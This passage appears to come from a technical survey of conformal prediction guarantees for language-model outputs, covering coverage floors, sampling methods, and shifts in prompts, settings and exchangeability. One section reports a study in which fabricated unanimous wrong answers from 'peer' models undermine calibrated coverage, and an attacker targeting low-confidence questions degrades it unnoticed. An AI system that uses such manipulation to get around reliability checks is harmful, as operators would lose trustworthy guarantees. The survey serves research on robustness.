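But this means the total bound counts sampling failures twice. Suppose 67 of 999 calibration prompts fail and the filter's limit is 10%. The threshold is the 900th smallest score, and the 67 failures are already among the 99 scores above it, so by the usual ranking argument the total failure rate is at most about 10%. MiRD's tighter bound adds the sampling failures again and gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.068, or 16.1%. With this score, an operator whose limit is well above the floor would do better with the ordinary conformal guarantee.

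The paper's most useful results are its measurements of the floor. The table shows the share of TriviaQA questions for which Llama 3.1 sampled no acceptable answer. In some rows, an answer counts as acceptable if a similarity model rates it close enough to the reference. The other rows use a stricter test, in which a language-inference model checks whether one answer implies the other and whether they contradict each other.

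| Model size | Rule for accepting an answer | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Similarity above 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 8 billion | Similarity above 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 8 billion | Similarity above 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| 8 billion | Implication | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| 70 billion | Implication | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

The larger model did better with 5 draws than the smaller one with 20. The acceptance rule mattered even more. Lowering the similarity cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 reduced the floor at 5 draws from 13.5% to 1.1%, even though the answers were no better. A reported floor is therefore hard to interpret unless the acceptance rule is reported with it.

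### Predicting how many draws a prompt needs

The methods so far give every prompt the same number of draws. Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, instead predict from the prompt how many draws are needed to include an acceptable response. Their method resembles the one Davidov and colleagues use to predict when the first unsafe reply will appear.

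The method, called Generative Prediction Sets (GPS), has five steps:

1. Train a model to predict, from the prompt alone, the probability p that a draw is acceptable.
2. Convert p into a number of draws q, the smallest number for which (1 − p)^q is at most α.
3. For each calibration prompt, record the number K of the first acceptable draw. If none of the M draws in the budget is acceptable, set K to M + 1.
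4. Compute how far K exceeds q for each calibration prompt, counting negative values as 0, and take the conformal quantile of these excesses.
5. For a new prompt, add this quantile to q. If the total is at most M, draw that many responses and return them all. Otherwise, abstain.

In the example, a perfect predictor with α = 0.05 gives q = 5 for the easy prompts and q = 149 for the hard ones. With a budget of 20, the system draws five responses to each easy prompt and abstains on the hard ones. Then 2.8% of all prompts receive a set with no acceptable response, compared with at least 6.7% if the system always answered. If the predictor gives every prompt the same p, the system abstains on every prompt, because more than 5% of calibration prompts have K = 21 and the total for every new prompt therefore exceeds the budget.

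The guarantee holds in finite samples no matter how poor the predictor is, but abstentions count as successes, so the failure rate among returned sets can exceed the limit. Because the number of draws depends only on the prompt, the system can generate all the responses in one batch.

#### Results on mathematics and code

Shahrokhi and colleagues compared GPS with Conformal Language Modeling (CLM), whose calibration either finds valid thresholds or fails for every prompt. In the main mathematics test, GPT-4o mini answered problems from the MATH benchmark with a budget of 25 draws. It found a correct answer to about 85% of them, so the floor was about 15%. The predictor used the internal activations of a small open model, Phi-2, because GPT-4o mini's were not available. The researchers gave GPS a stricter target (8.1% for a 10% limit) to match CLM's guarantee, which holds with 95% probability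 over calibration sets.

At a limit of 10%, GPS abstained on 29% of problems, while CLM never found valid thresholds. At 20%, GPS abstained on 7% of problems, and CLM failed in at least 90% of trials. Being able to abstain on particular prompts therefore made a large difference at both limits.

GPS still abstained much more often than necessary. With a floor of 15% and a target of 8.1%, a perfect predictor could have abstained on only about 7% of problems. At the 10% limit, abstentions and successful sets together covered 93% of problems. About 64% of problems received a set with a correct answer and 7% received a set without one, so about one returned set in ten failed. The sets were based on about 21 draws on average, which is a lot for a person to check.

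How often the method abstained depended heavily on the quality of the predictor. A simpler version that used only the probability of the prompt's text abstained on every MATH problem at the 10% limit. On MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks where a response had to pass all the tests, even the version with internal activations abstained on every task at that limit. Shahrokhi and colleagues suggest that its training set of 150 tasks was too small. With the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B on MATH, both versions abstained on every problem even at a limit of 50%.

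### Adding an "everything else" option

Noorani and colleagues let a set include a special label, "everything else", for every answer the model has not sampled. A set that contains all the sampled answers and this label can't be wrong, but the user learns from it only that the correct answer may not be among the sampled answers. They therefore aim to include the label as rarely as possible.

To decide when to include it, they estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the answers that have not yet appeared. The Good–Turing estimate of this mass is the number of answers seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. Suppose 20 draws, grouped by meaning, give one answer 13 times, another twice and five others once each. The estimated missing mass is then 5/20, or 25%.

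Each sampled answer has a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" has a score of 2 minus the missing mass. The set includes every option whose score is at or below a conformal threshold. Because "everything else" always scores at least 1, the set includes it only if it also includes every sampled answer. If the threshold is 1.8, the set includes "everything else" whenever the missing mass is at least 20%.

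A related estimate determines when to stop sampling. The next draw should reduce the missing mass by about 2D/t², where D is the number of answers seen exactly twice and t is the number of draws so far. In the example, this is 2 × 1/400, or 0.5 percentage points. The system stops when the expected reduction falls below a cut-off, which is chosen on separate data to keep the average number of draws within budget. Prompts where further sampling looks useful therefore get more draws.

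The coverage theorem holds in finite samples at any target level, but a set that includes "everything else" counts as correct. The missing mass also depends only on the model's answers, not on whether they are true. If a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times, the estimated missing mass is 0 although the correct answer is absent. Calibration preserves the guarantee by giving such a prompt a score of 2. But if the share of these confident mistakes exceeds α, the threshold rises to 2 and every set must include "everything else".

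#### How often the option appeared

Noorani and colleagues compared their method with CLM and SCOPE-Gen after adding its "everything else" label to both, and gave all three the same average number of draws. On 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, answered by Mixtral-8x7B with a coverage target of 95%, the label appeared in 16% of their method's sets, compared with 70% for CLM and 61% for SCOPE-Gen. Their method's coverage was 95%, so at least 79% of its sets must have contained a correct sampled answer.

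The advantage depended on the task and the target. At a target of 97% on the same problems, the label appeared in 48% of sets. On a task about recognising geometric shapes, it appeared in 7% of sets at a target of 60%, compared with about 40% for the other methods. At a target of 90%, it appeared in 76% of sets, almost the same as CLM's 77%. The pattern was similar for GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, where the label appeared in 4% of sets at a target of 60% and in 40% at a target of 80%.

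### What each method returns below the floor

The table applies the methods to the running example, with 20 draws, 999 calibration prompts of which 67 fail, and a limit of 5%.

| Method | What the operator gets | What a user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the floor | A warning that the limit must be at least 6.8% | Nothing until the operator changes the limit or budget |
| Choose the budget with a confidence bound | A finding that 20 draws are not enough | An abstention on every prompt |
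| Bound sampling and selection failures | A bound of about 11.5% instead of 5% | A set with all 20 draws |
| Predict the number of draws | A valid 5% limit, with abstentions counted as successes | A set or an abstention, depending on the prompt |
| Add "everything else" | A valid 5% limit, with "everything else" counted as a success | A set for every prompt, sometimes with a warning that the answer may be missing |

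Here, each of the last two methods must abstain or add the label on at least 1.7% of prompts, which is the difference between the floor and the limit. These methods seem most useful when a person or a stronger model can take over the flagged prompts. If neither is available, estimating the floor is cheaper and shows the operator whether to pay for more draws or for a better model.

### Floors for tone and safety

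Nearly all of these tests use questions with reference answers. The main exception is code, which has to pass tests. For a property such as tone or safety, the floor is often close to zero, because a chatbot can usually produce a polite draft within a few attempts and a fixed refusal always satisfies a rule against legal advice.

The floor matters again when the admission function also requires the response to answer the question, as it should. If a customer asks "Should I sue my landlord?", almost every direct answer breaks the rule, and more draws may not help. The operator then has to decide whether a referral to a lawyer counts as acceptable, and that decision could change the floor more than any increase in the sampling budget.

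Estimating the floor and predicting the number of draws require only an admission function, so both apply unchanged to properties other than factual accuracy. MiRD's filter needs a reference answer to score, but a request for a polite reply has no single reference answer. The missing-mass method also assumes one correct answer. Twenty polite replies with different content would give an estimated missing mass of 100%, even though all of them are acceptable.

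A scoring model's false acceptances can also make the measured floor too low, and each prompt is more likely to receive one as the number of draws grows. If the scoring model wrongly accepts 2% of unacceptable responses and its errors are independent, about 87% of the prompts with no acceptable response will appear to have one after 100 draws. The measured floor would fall with more draws even if the language model could never produce an acceptable response to those prompts. Before trusting a low floor, the operator should have people check the prompts for which the scoring model accepted only one or two draws.

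## How real prompts break exchangeability

Every guarantee so far assumes that the next example is exchangeable with the calibration examples. An example is the full record of one use: the prompt, the model and its settings, the sampled response, and its label from an annotator or scoring model. A change in any of these can break the assumption, and then the ranking argument no longer applies, even if the calibration was done correctly. For instance, an operator might calibrate on last year's prompts, move to a cheaper version of the model, or give the annotators new guidelines.

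A change in the prompts doesn't affect the guarantee if the distribution of the scores stays the same, because the argument uses only the scores. For example, customers could start writing in capital letters without affecting the guarantee, as long as this doesn't change that distribution.

Most of the experiments described so far can't show whether exchangeability holds in use. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into calibration and test prompts, which makes the two exchangeable by design. The results confirm that the methods work when prompts are exchangeable, but they are weak evidence about how the methods will perform on the prompts customers send next month.

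### Dependence between tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. Campos and colleagues list this as a violation of exchangeability, which most methods avoid by working with whole sentences or responses. Conformal guarantees can still apply to generated text, because exchangeability concerns the order of the examples and allows dependence within each one. If the prompts are independent draws and the model answers each in the same way with fresh randomness, the prompt-response pairs are also independent draws, however strongly the words within a response depend on each other. Similarly, a survey can draw a random sample of households even though the members of a household resemble each other.

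The dependence does matter when each token is an example. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023) calibrated the set of tokens from which a model picks the next one, using 245,923 token positions from 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, or about 25 per sentence. A sentence on an obscure subject can add 25 hard positions at once, so the sample contains less information than the same number of independent positions would.

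Another problem is that people wrote the text before each position in the calibration data, but in use the model continues its own earlier tokens, which may be stranger than human text.

Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, build prediction sets by giving more weight to calibration positions where the model's internal state was similar to its current one. In German-to-English translation with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, their sets contained the correct next token about 89% of the time and included a quarter of the vocabulary on average. The sets from conformal nucleus sampling included 99% of the vocabulary, which is too much to be useful. Ulmer and colleagues measured coverage by feeding the model a reference translation, because free generation has no single correct next token, so the test doesn't show what happens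 when the model continues its own text.

### Test questions in place of user traffic

An operator who has no customers yet may calibrate on a benchmark, whose prompts can differ a lot from real ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares MT-Bench, a set of 80 test prompts, with WildBench, a set of 1,024 prompts from real users. The WildBench prompts were longer, averaging 499 tokens compared with 92, and GPT-4o mini rated them as more complex, at 4.31 out of 5 compared with 3.85.

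Prompts from another company's users are not a safe substitute either. WildChat, the public log that most of the studies below use, comes from people who shared their conversations in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The table shows some of the topics for users active on at most ten days.

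| Topic | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |

WildChat's users most resembled the heaviest users of Bing Copilot, and Hicke and Tomlinson warn against treating WildChat's users as typical. Prompts also vary with the type of service. Those in *Search Arena* (2025), a log of conversations with models that can search the web, were on average about a tenth as long as WildChat's.

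Another public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations with 25 models. An operator could borrow its prompts but would need to generate new responses and have them labelled, because the logged responses come from other models. The log also has less information about users than WildChat (*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, 2026), so it is harder to check who sent the prompts.

The mix of prompts can change the violation rate even if the system handles each kind of prompt exactly as before. Suppose a filtered chatbot breaks its rule on 1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of hard ones:

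| Ordinary prompts | Hard prompts | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.7% |

An operator who calibrates on the first mix can certify a 2% limit, but the rate on the second mix is more than three times that. Even a 5% limit fails once hard prompts exceed about 21% of traffic.

### Change over time

The mix also changes within a single service. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English prompts from different parts of WildChat, using a version that covered April 2023 to May 2024. It used MAUVE, which rates the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1, with 1 the most similar.

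| Collections compared | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Two random samples | 0.96 |
| Groups of users with different habits | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later prompts | 0.54 |
| Different regions, such as California and Paris | 0.05 |

Similarity fell as the gap in time grew. In a small sample that the researchers read themselves, later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions.

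Seegmiller and Preum also tested whether the differences matter. They trained one model on prompts from one part of the log and another on prompts from the part used for testing, then had GPT-4o choose the better response. When the parts differed in time, the first model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. When they came from different user groups, it lost about 87% and won 2%. Yet by MAUVE, the user groups were slightly more similar than the time periods. The gap over time may have been smaller partly because both models in that comparison trained on earlier prompts. Still, the result suggests that the similarity of two sets of prompts is a poor guide to how much harm a shift does. The experiment measured the quality of fine-tuned models, so it doesn't provide an estimate of lost coverage.

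Over six months in 2024, the share of Bing Copilot requests that were simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, and the share that asked it to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users changed little and that new users with different habits caused most of the shift. An operator who recalibrates only on prompts from long-standing users would therefore miss much of the shift.

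### Conversations and templates

Prompts from the same conversation resemble each other, so they are not independent draws. Suppose the 999 calibration prompts come from 111 conversations with nine prompts each. As an extreme case, suppose the chatbot breaks its rule on every prompt in a conversation or on none. The exact binomial test allows 38 violations, which means at most four bad conversations. If the true violation rate is 5%, a sample of 111 conversations contains four or fewer bad ones about 34% of the time, although the operator intended a failure probability of 5%.

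Conformal risk control is affected much less in this example. It allows 49 violations, or five conversations, so a prompt from a new conversation breaks the rule with probability 6/112, or 5.4%. The average over calibration sets is nearly right, but results vary from one calibration to the next far more than the operator expects.

The usual remedy is to treat each conversation as one example, with a loss of 1 if any reply breaks the rule. The operator then needs many conversations, not just many prompts. Calibrating only on opening prompts is easier, but it would leave out many of the difficult cases. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported a failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up prompts and 12% of those with a single prompt. Longer conversations have more chances to fail, so this difference doesn't prove that later replies are worse.

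Conversation labels also miss some of the dependence between prompts, because users often edit a prompt and send it again in a new conversation. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story requests in WildChat, traced edited prompts back to earlier ones. In 94.2% of cases, the earlier prompt was in a different conversation. Grouping prompts by user is therefore safer where possible, but WildChat identifies users only by hashed IP address, which several people may share.

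Automated prompts cause even larger clusters. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of conversations in WildChat-4.8M, a larger version of the log, were templated, meaning that at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. The most common template, instructions for a chatbot in a gaming group, accounted for 200,698 conversations, or 6.3%. Nine of the ten most common templates arrived mostly in bursts after September 2024. A calibration set from the previous month would have contained few or none of them.

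Researchers often remove some of the prompts that repeat a template. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) kept at most five WildChat prompts with the same first 100 characters. This makes a research dataset more varied, but it can make a calibration set less representative. Suppose 39% of a service's prompts come from templates, and responses break the rule 10% of the time for these prompts and 1% of the time for the rest. The true violation rate is 4.5%, but a calibration set with almost no template prompts would give an estimate of about 1%. An operator who wants a guarantee for the average prompt should keep repeats in the same proportion as in the service's traffic, and account for the dependence between them when computing confidence bounds.

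### Users who retry or adapt

Customers also respond to what the chatbot writes, most simply by asking again. If each independent draw has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, the chance of at least one violation in 50 draws is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. This assumes that every prompt has the same 1% rate. If instead 5% of prompts have a 20% rate and the rest never fail, the average is still 1%, but 50 draws lead to a violation on only about 5% of prompts.

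Retries also change the mix of prompts in the traffic. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) includes a conversation in which a user repeats a request for wallpaper ideas with only the word "Best" added. People probably do this more often when the first reply was poor, so hard prompts become more common. In the example with 5% hard prompts, suppose customers send each ordinary prompt once and each hard one five times. Hard prompts then make up 25 of every 120, and the violation rate rises from 1.95% to about 5%. A calibration set drawn from the full traffic would include these repeats unless duplicates were removed.

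A user who rewrites a request after every refusal is a more serious problem. The rewritten prompts depend on the threshold set during calibration, so no calibration set collected before deployment can represent them.

### Changes to the model's settings

The operator can also break exchangeability by changing the model, even if the prompts stay the same. If the operator trains a new version and has both models' probabilities, it can correct for the change, as conformal policy control does. Smaller changes are easier to overlook. Many services adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens, or use quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory.

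Changing the temperature can change which answers a conformal threshold keeps, even if their ranking stays the same. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three answers at temperature 1, and the second answer is correct. At temperature 2, the probabilities become 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature 0.5, they become 78%, 20% and 2%. If an operator calibrates at temperature 2 and the threshold keeps every answer with a probability of at least 25%, the set includes the correct answer at temperature 2, but at temperature 0.5 it contains only the first answer, which is wrong.

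In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured how much such changes reduce coverage. They tested eight models, most with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice or classification datasets. They combined three levels of precision with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2, for 12 configurations. In the main test, they deployed each model at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5, and calibrated it for 90% coverage under each of the 12 configurations in turn.

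The table gives average coverage over the eight models. "Same settings" means that calibration used the deployed configuration. The last two columns cover the other 11 configurations.

| Dataset | Same settings | Other settings: average | Other settings: worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

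On the fourth dataset, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The size and direction of the effect also depended on the model. On DBpedia-14, average coverage under other settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another, so an operator can't predict the effect from the change in settings alone.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either temperature or precision is enough to reduce coverage. Their main comparisons don't establish this for precision, because the mismatched calibrations also include different temperatures. The averages also include temperature changes as large as 2 to 0.5, which an operator is unlikely to make by accident.

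Calibrating on a mixture of all 12 configurations still gave coverage of only 68.6% on MMLU-Pro. A threshold calibrated this way is valid only if the deployed system uses the same mixture. Calibrating each configuration separately and taking the most cautious threshold restored coverage in nearly every case but produced larger sets. For an operator who controls the settings, it seems simpler to record them with the calibration set and recalibrate after any change.

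### Pressure from other agents

Text around a question can also change how a model scores the answers. In some systems, language models read each other's answers before giving their own. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models that answered alone, then tested them after showing them answers attributed to other models.

The experiment used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. The test repeated each question with an invented conversation of six messages from "peers" and kept the calibrated threshold the same. The table shows how often the prediction set contained the correct answer, averaged over three runs.

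| Peers' answers | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All give the same wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.3% |
| Mixed | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| All give the correct answer | 94.1% | 99.8% |

When Hu and Su gave each model its own threshold instead of one shared by all four, coverage under unanimous wrong answers from peers was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B, but stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, was the most confident before it saw any peers' answers, yet its coverage fell to 63%.

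Average coverage can hide a more targeted attack. Hu and Su combined the four models' probabilities into one predictor and examined questions where the correct answer had barely made it into the set. Wrong peers reduced coverage on these questions from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage fell to 76%. Finding these questions requires knowing the correct answers, but an attacker could instead pick the 10% on which the system reports the least confidence. Coverage on those fell from 92% to 52%. If the attacker left the other questions alone, overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, which an operator might not notice.

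The smaller sets can also lead to worse decisions. Under one proposed safety rule, a system acts on its own if the set contains only one answer and otherwise asks a person. Among questions where pressure changed the combined predictor's answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5-32B.

When Hu and Su calibrated on answers given under the same pressure, coverage returned to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Calibrating this way also requires the operator to know in advance what pressure the model will face. An attacker can write a different conversation after calibration, so there is no fixed distribution to sample from or to reweight the calibration prompts toward.

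Both this study and the audit of settings use fixed lists of answers, which makes coverage easy to measure. The effect on free text could be much larger or smaller. In the legal-advice example, a separate scoring model rates the replies, so a change in temperature or peer pressure would affect the guarantee mainly by changing what the chatbot writes.

### Bounding the lost coverage

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) derives a limit on how much coverage can be lost. The limit uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome.

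Let S be the list of all n + 1 scores, with the new one last, and let Sⁱ be the list after the new example and the i-th calibration example have swapped places. For split conformal prediction,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n+1)) · Σ d(S, Sⁱ),

where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists, and the sum runs over the n calibration examples. If the examples are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing, every distance is 0, and the formula gives the usual guarantee. The bound requires no assumption about how the examples depend on each other. If they are independent, each term is at most twice the distance between the i-th example and the new one.

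The bound can be very loose. In the example where the share of hard prompts rises from 5% to 30%, the distance between the old and new examples is 0.25 if nothing changes within each kind of prompt. The bound for independent examples then allows coverage to fall by up to 50 percentage points. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that when all the calibration examples come from one distribution, a simpler argument limits the loss to the distance itself, or 25 points. The violation rate in this example rises by only 4.75 points.

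If the average distance in the formula reaches 1 − α, the guaranteed coverage is zero. This happens easily with text. If a system adds the current date to every prompt, for example, no new prompt is identical to an old one, so the distance between new and old prompts is 1, even if the chatbot breaks its rule exactly as often as before.

The distance is also hard to estimate, because nobody knows the probability of each possible prompt. Two samples of 1,000 long prompts may have no prompts in common even if they come from the same distribution, so comparing how often each prompt appears would give a distance of 1. A classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones is more informative. If it is right 70% of the time on equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 0.4, but the coverage guarantee requires an upper limit on the distance, not a lower one. Similarity measures such as MAUVE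 don't help either, because no formula converts them into lost coverage.

Barber and colleagues also allow the operator to give some calibration examples less weight, as long as the weights don't depend on the data. If prompts change gradually, the operator can reduce the weight by 1% for each step back in time, so that the oldest and least similar examples count least. These weights add up to at most 99, however long the log is, so the threshold is about as variable as one from 99 examples. Setting all the weights to zero avoids any loss of coverage, but the method then has to return every possible answer.

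The formula above uses distances between scores, which can be much smaller than distances between prompts. For example, adding the date to every prompt might not affect the scores at all. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) gives a generally tighter bound based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. But estimating either distance between scores directly requires scores for new examples, and most of the methods here need labels to compute them. An operator with enough new labels to estimate the distance could use them to measure the violation rate directly or to recalibrate.

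## Reweighting calibration prompts and covering kinds of prompts

An operator who has no labels for this month's prompts can often still collect the prompts. If only the mix of prompts has changed, these unlabeled prompts can be enough to correct the calibration. The operator gives more weight to calibration prompts of the kinds that have become more common, and less to the others.

This correction assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of prompts changes but the distribution of the loss on any given prompt stays the same. The assumption allows for a rise in questions about evictions, but not for a new version of the chatbot or new annotation guidelines, because those change the loss on the same prompt.

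### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how many times more common prompt x is after deployment than in calibration. Their method changes split conformal prediction as follows:

1. Give each calibration score the weight w(x) of its prompt, and compute w for the new prompt too.
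2. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Treat the new prompt's score as infinitely large, since it is unknown.
4. Take as the threshold the smallest value such that the scores at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

If every ratio is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. The proof is similar too, except that the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 examples under exchangeability, while under covariate shift its chance of being a particular one is proportional to that example's ratio. The weights account for this difference. Only the relative sizes of the ratios matter, so the operator can multiply them all by the same constant.

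*Conformal Risk Control* includes a weighted version of its rule. This version picks the smallest λ for which the weighted mean loss is at most α, with the new prompt's loss set to its maximum.

#### An example with two kinds of prompt

Suppose again that a filtered chatbot breaks its rule on 1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of hard ones, and that the share of hard prompts rises from 5% to 30%.

| | Ordinary prompts | Hard prompts |
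|---|---|---|
| Share in calibration | 95% | 5% |
| Share after deployment | 70% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.74 | 6 |
| Number in the calibration set | 949 | 50 |
| Violations | 9 | 10 |
| Weighted violations | 6.6 | 60 |

Before weighting, the 19 violations are far below the 49 that a 5% limit allows. Weighting raises their count to 66.6 out of a total of 999, or 6.7%, so the operator needs a stricter filter.

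How strict the filter must be depends on the new prompt, because that prompt's weight enters the calculation. Suppose a stricter filter leaves 9 ordinary and 7 hard violations, with a total weight of 48.6. For a new ordinary prompt, the weighted mean loss is 49.4/1,000, or 4.9%, so the filter passes. For a new hard prompt, the mean is 54.6/1,005, or 5.4%, so it fails. An operator who wants a single threshold can use the largest weight for every new prompt, which is slightly more cautious than necessary.

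Weighting also makes the threshold more variable, because a few hard prompts now have a large influence. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this. In the example it is about 431, so the threshold varies roughly as much as one computed from 431 unweighted prompts. In a test by Tibshirani and colleagues, the spread of coverage closely matched that of the unweighted method with a calibration set as large as the effective sample size.

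Some theoretical bounds depend on the largest ratio instead and can be far too pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere. Under a bound that scales with the largest ratio, the calibration set counts as 21 times smaller than it is, although its effective size is roughly 80% of its actual size. The paper obtains a guarantee for the specific calibration set used by running the weighted method at a stricter level.

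But the largest ratio does matter for rare harms. With a limit of 0.1% and no violations, ordinary conformal risk control needs 999 calibration prompts. If a new prompt can have a weight of 6, the total weight of the calibration prompts must be at least 5,994, which takes about six times as many prompts.

#### Kinds of prompt that calibration missed

The guarantee requires that every kind of prompt that can arrive after deployment had some chance of appearing in calibration. If a company calibrates only on English prompts and then opens the chatbot to Spanish speakers, the ratio for Spanish prompts is infinite, and reweighting the English prompts cannot show how often the chatbot breaks its rule in Spanish.

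A kind of prompt that was possible but very rare during calibration causes a milder problem. Suppose it made up 0.1% of prompts then and makes up 10% now, so its ratio is 100. A calibration set of 999 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of this kind. If it contains none, a new prompt of this kind accounts for 100 of a total weight of 1,000, or 10%, which exceeds a 5% limit even if no calibration prompt ends in a violation. The rule then picks the strictest setting and the chatbot refuses. Refusing is the right response to a lack of evidence, but it depends on knowing that the ratio is 100.

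### Estimating the ratio for text

The guarantee is exact only if the operator knows the ratios, and later theory such as *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) makes the same assumption. Suppose the operator in the example estimates the new share of hard prompts at 20% when it is actually 30%, and picks a filter that would give a 5% violation rate under the estimated mix. If the filter leaves violations on 1% of ordinary prompts and 21% of hard ones, the true rate is 7%.

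The usual way to estimate the ratios is to train a classifier to tell new prompts from calibration prompts. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a prompt a 75% chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. This requires no labels for the new prompts.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the approach on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five input variables and a coverage target of 90%. After an artificial shift, coverage fell to 82.2% without weights, but was 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones. One of their two classifiers, a random forest, sometimes gave a case a 100% chance of being new. This makes the ratio infinite, so they limited the forest's probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

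Reweighting is much harder with text than with five variables. A classifier may separate old and new prompts perfectly because of a detail that has no effect on the loss, such as a date in the system prompt. The calibration prompts then have almost no weight compared with the new one, and the method returns every answer or refuses every prompt. Most methods therefore first convert each prompt into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers that represents its meaning.

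Embeddings can also discard information that matters. "Can tenants withhold rent?" and "Can I withhold my rent?" may have nearly the same embedding, but the second is more likely to be answered with legal advice. If such personal questions become more common, the violation rate rises among prompts with that embedding, and weights based on the embedding cannot correct for it.

Sometimes the operator can avoid this problem by using a simpler variable. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if the shift acts only through a variable such as a patient's ancestry, the ratio for that variable is enough, however complex the other data are. For example, if a chatbot's traffic has shifted from its website to its phone app, but the prompts within each channel are the same as before, the operator only needs the share of prompts from each channel. This seems safer than estimating a ratio from hundreds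 of dimensions, as long as the prompts within each channel haven't changed.

### Tests of reweighting on language models

The two main tests of estimated ratios on language models measured correct answers or factual accuracy. The methods need only a score or loss for each output, so an operator could also apply them to toxicity or legal advice.

#### A batch of prompts from a new subject

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) propose DS-CP, a method for a batch of unlabelled prompts from a new domain. It trains a classifier on embeddings of the old and new prompts to estimate the ratios it uses as weights. Its only difference from weighted conformal prediction is that it replaces the new prompt's own weight with the largest weight of any calibration prompt, so that one extreme ratio can't make the method return every answer.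 The whole batch then has the same threshold.

This makes the method more useful but removes some protection. In the example with the rare kind of prompt, every calibration prompt has a weight of 0.9, so DS-CP would use 0.9 for the new prompt too, instead of 100. It would therefore answer these prompts with no evidence about how often the answers are wrong.

Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus a gap. The gap is the weighted version of the one in Barber and colleagues' total variation bound, so it depends on how much the scores differ between calibration and the new domain. An operator can't measure that difference without labels. The theorem therefore shows when the method should work, but it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage in a particular case.

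The experiments with DS-CP used 16 open models and multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects of the MMLU benchmark, with calibration on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. The standard method's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs for every model, and below it on more than half the pairs for several models. DS-CP had higher median coverage than the standard method for every model. It helped most where the standard method's coverage was far too low and changed little where coverage was already adequate. Its prediction sets were modestly larger than the standard method's.

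Results were similar with three embedding models and three kinds of classifier. Giving the new prompt less than the largest calibration weight led to low coverage on some pairs, while giving it a multiple of that weight made the sets much larger. Lin and colleagues compared DS-CP mainly with the standard method, so it is unclear how much DS-CP improves on other corrections for shift.

#### A stream of changing prompts

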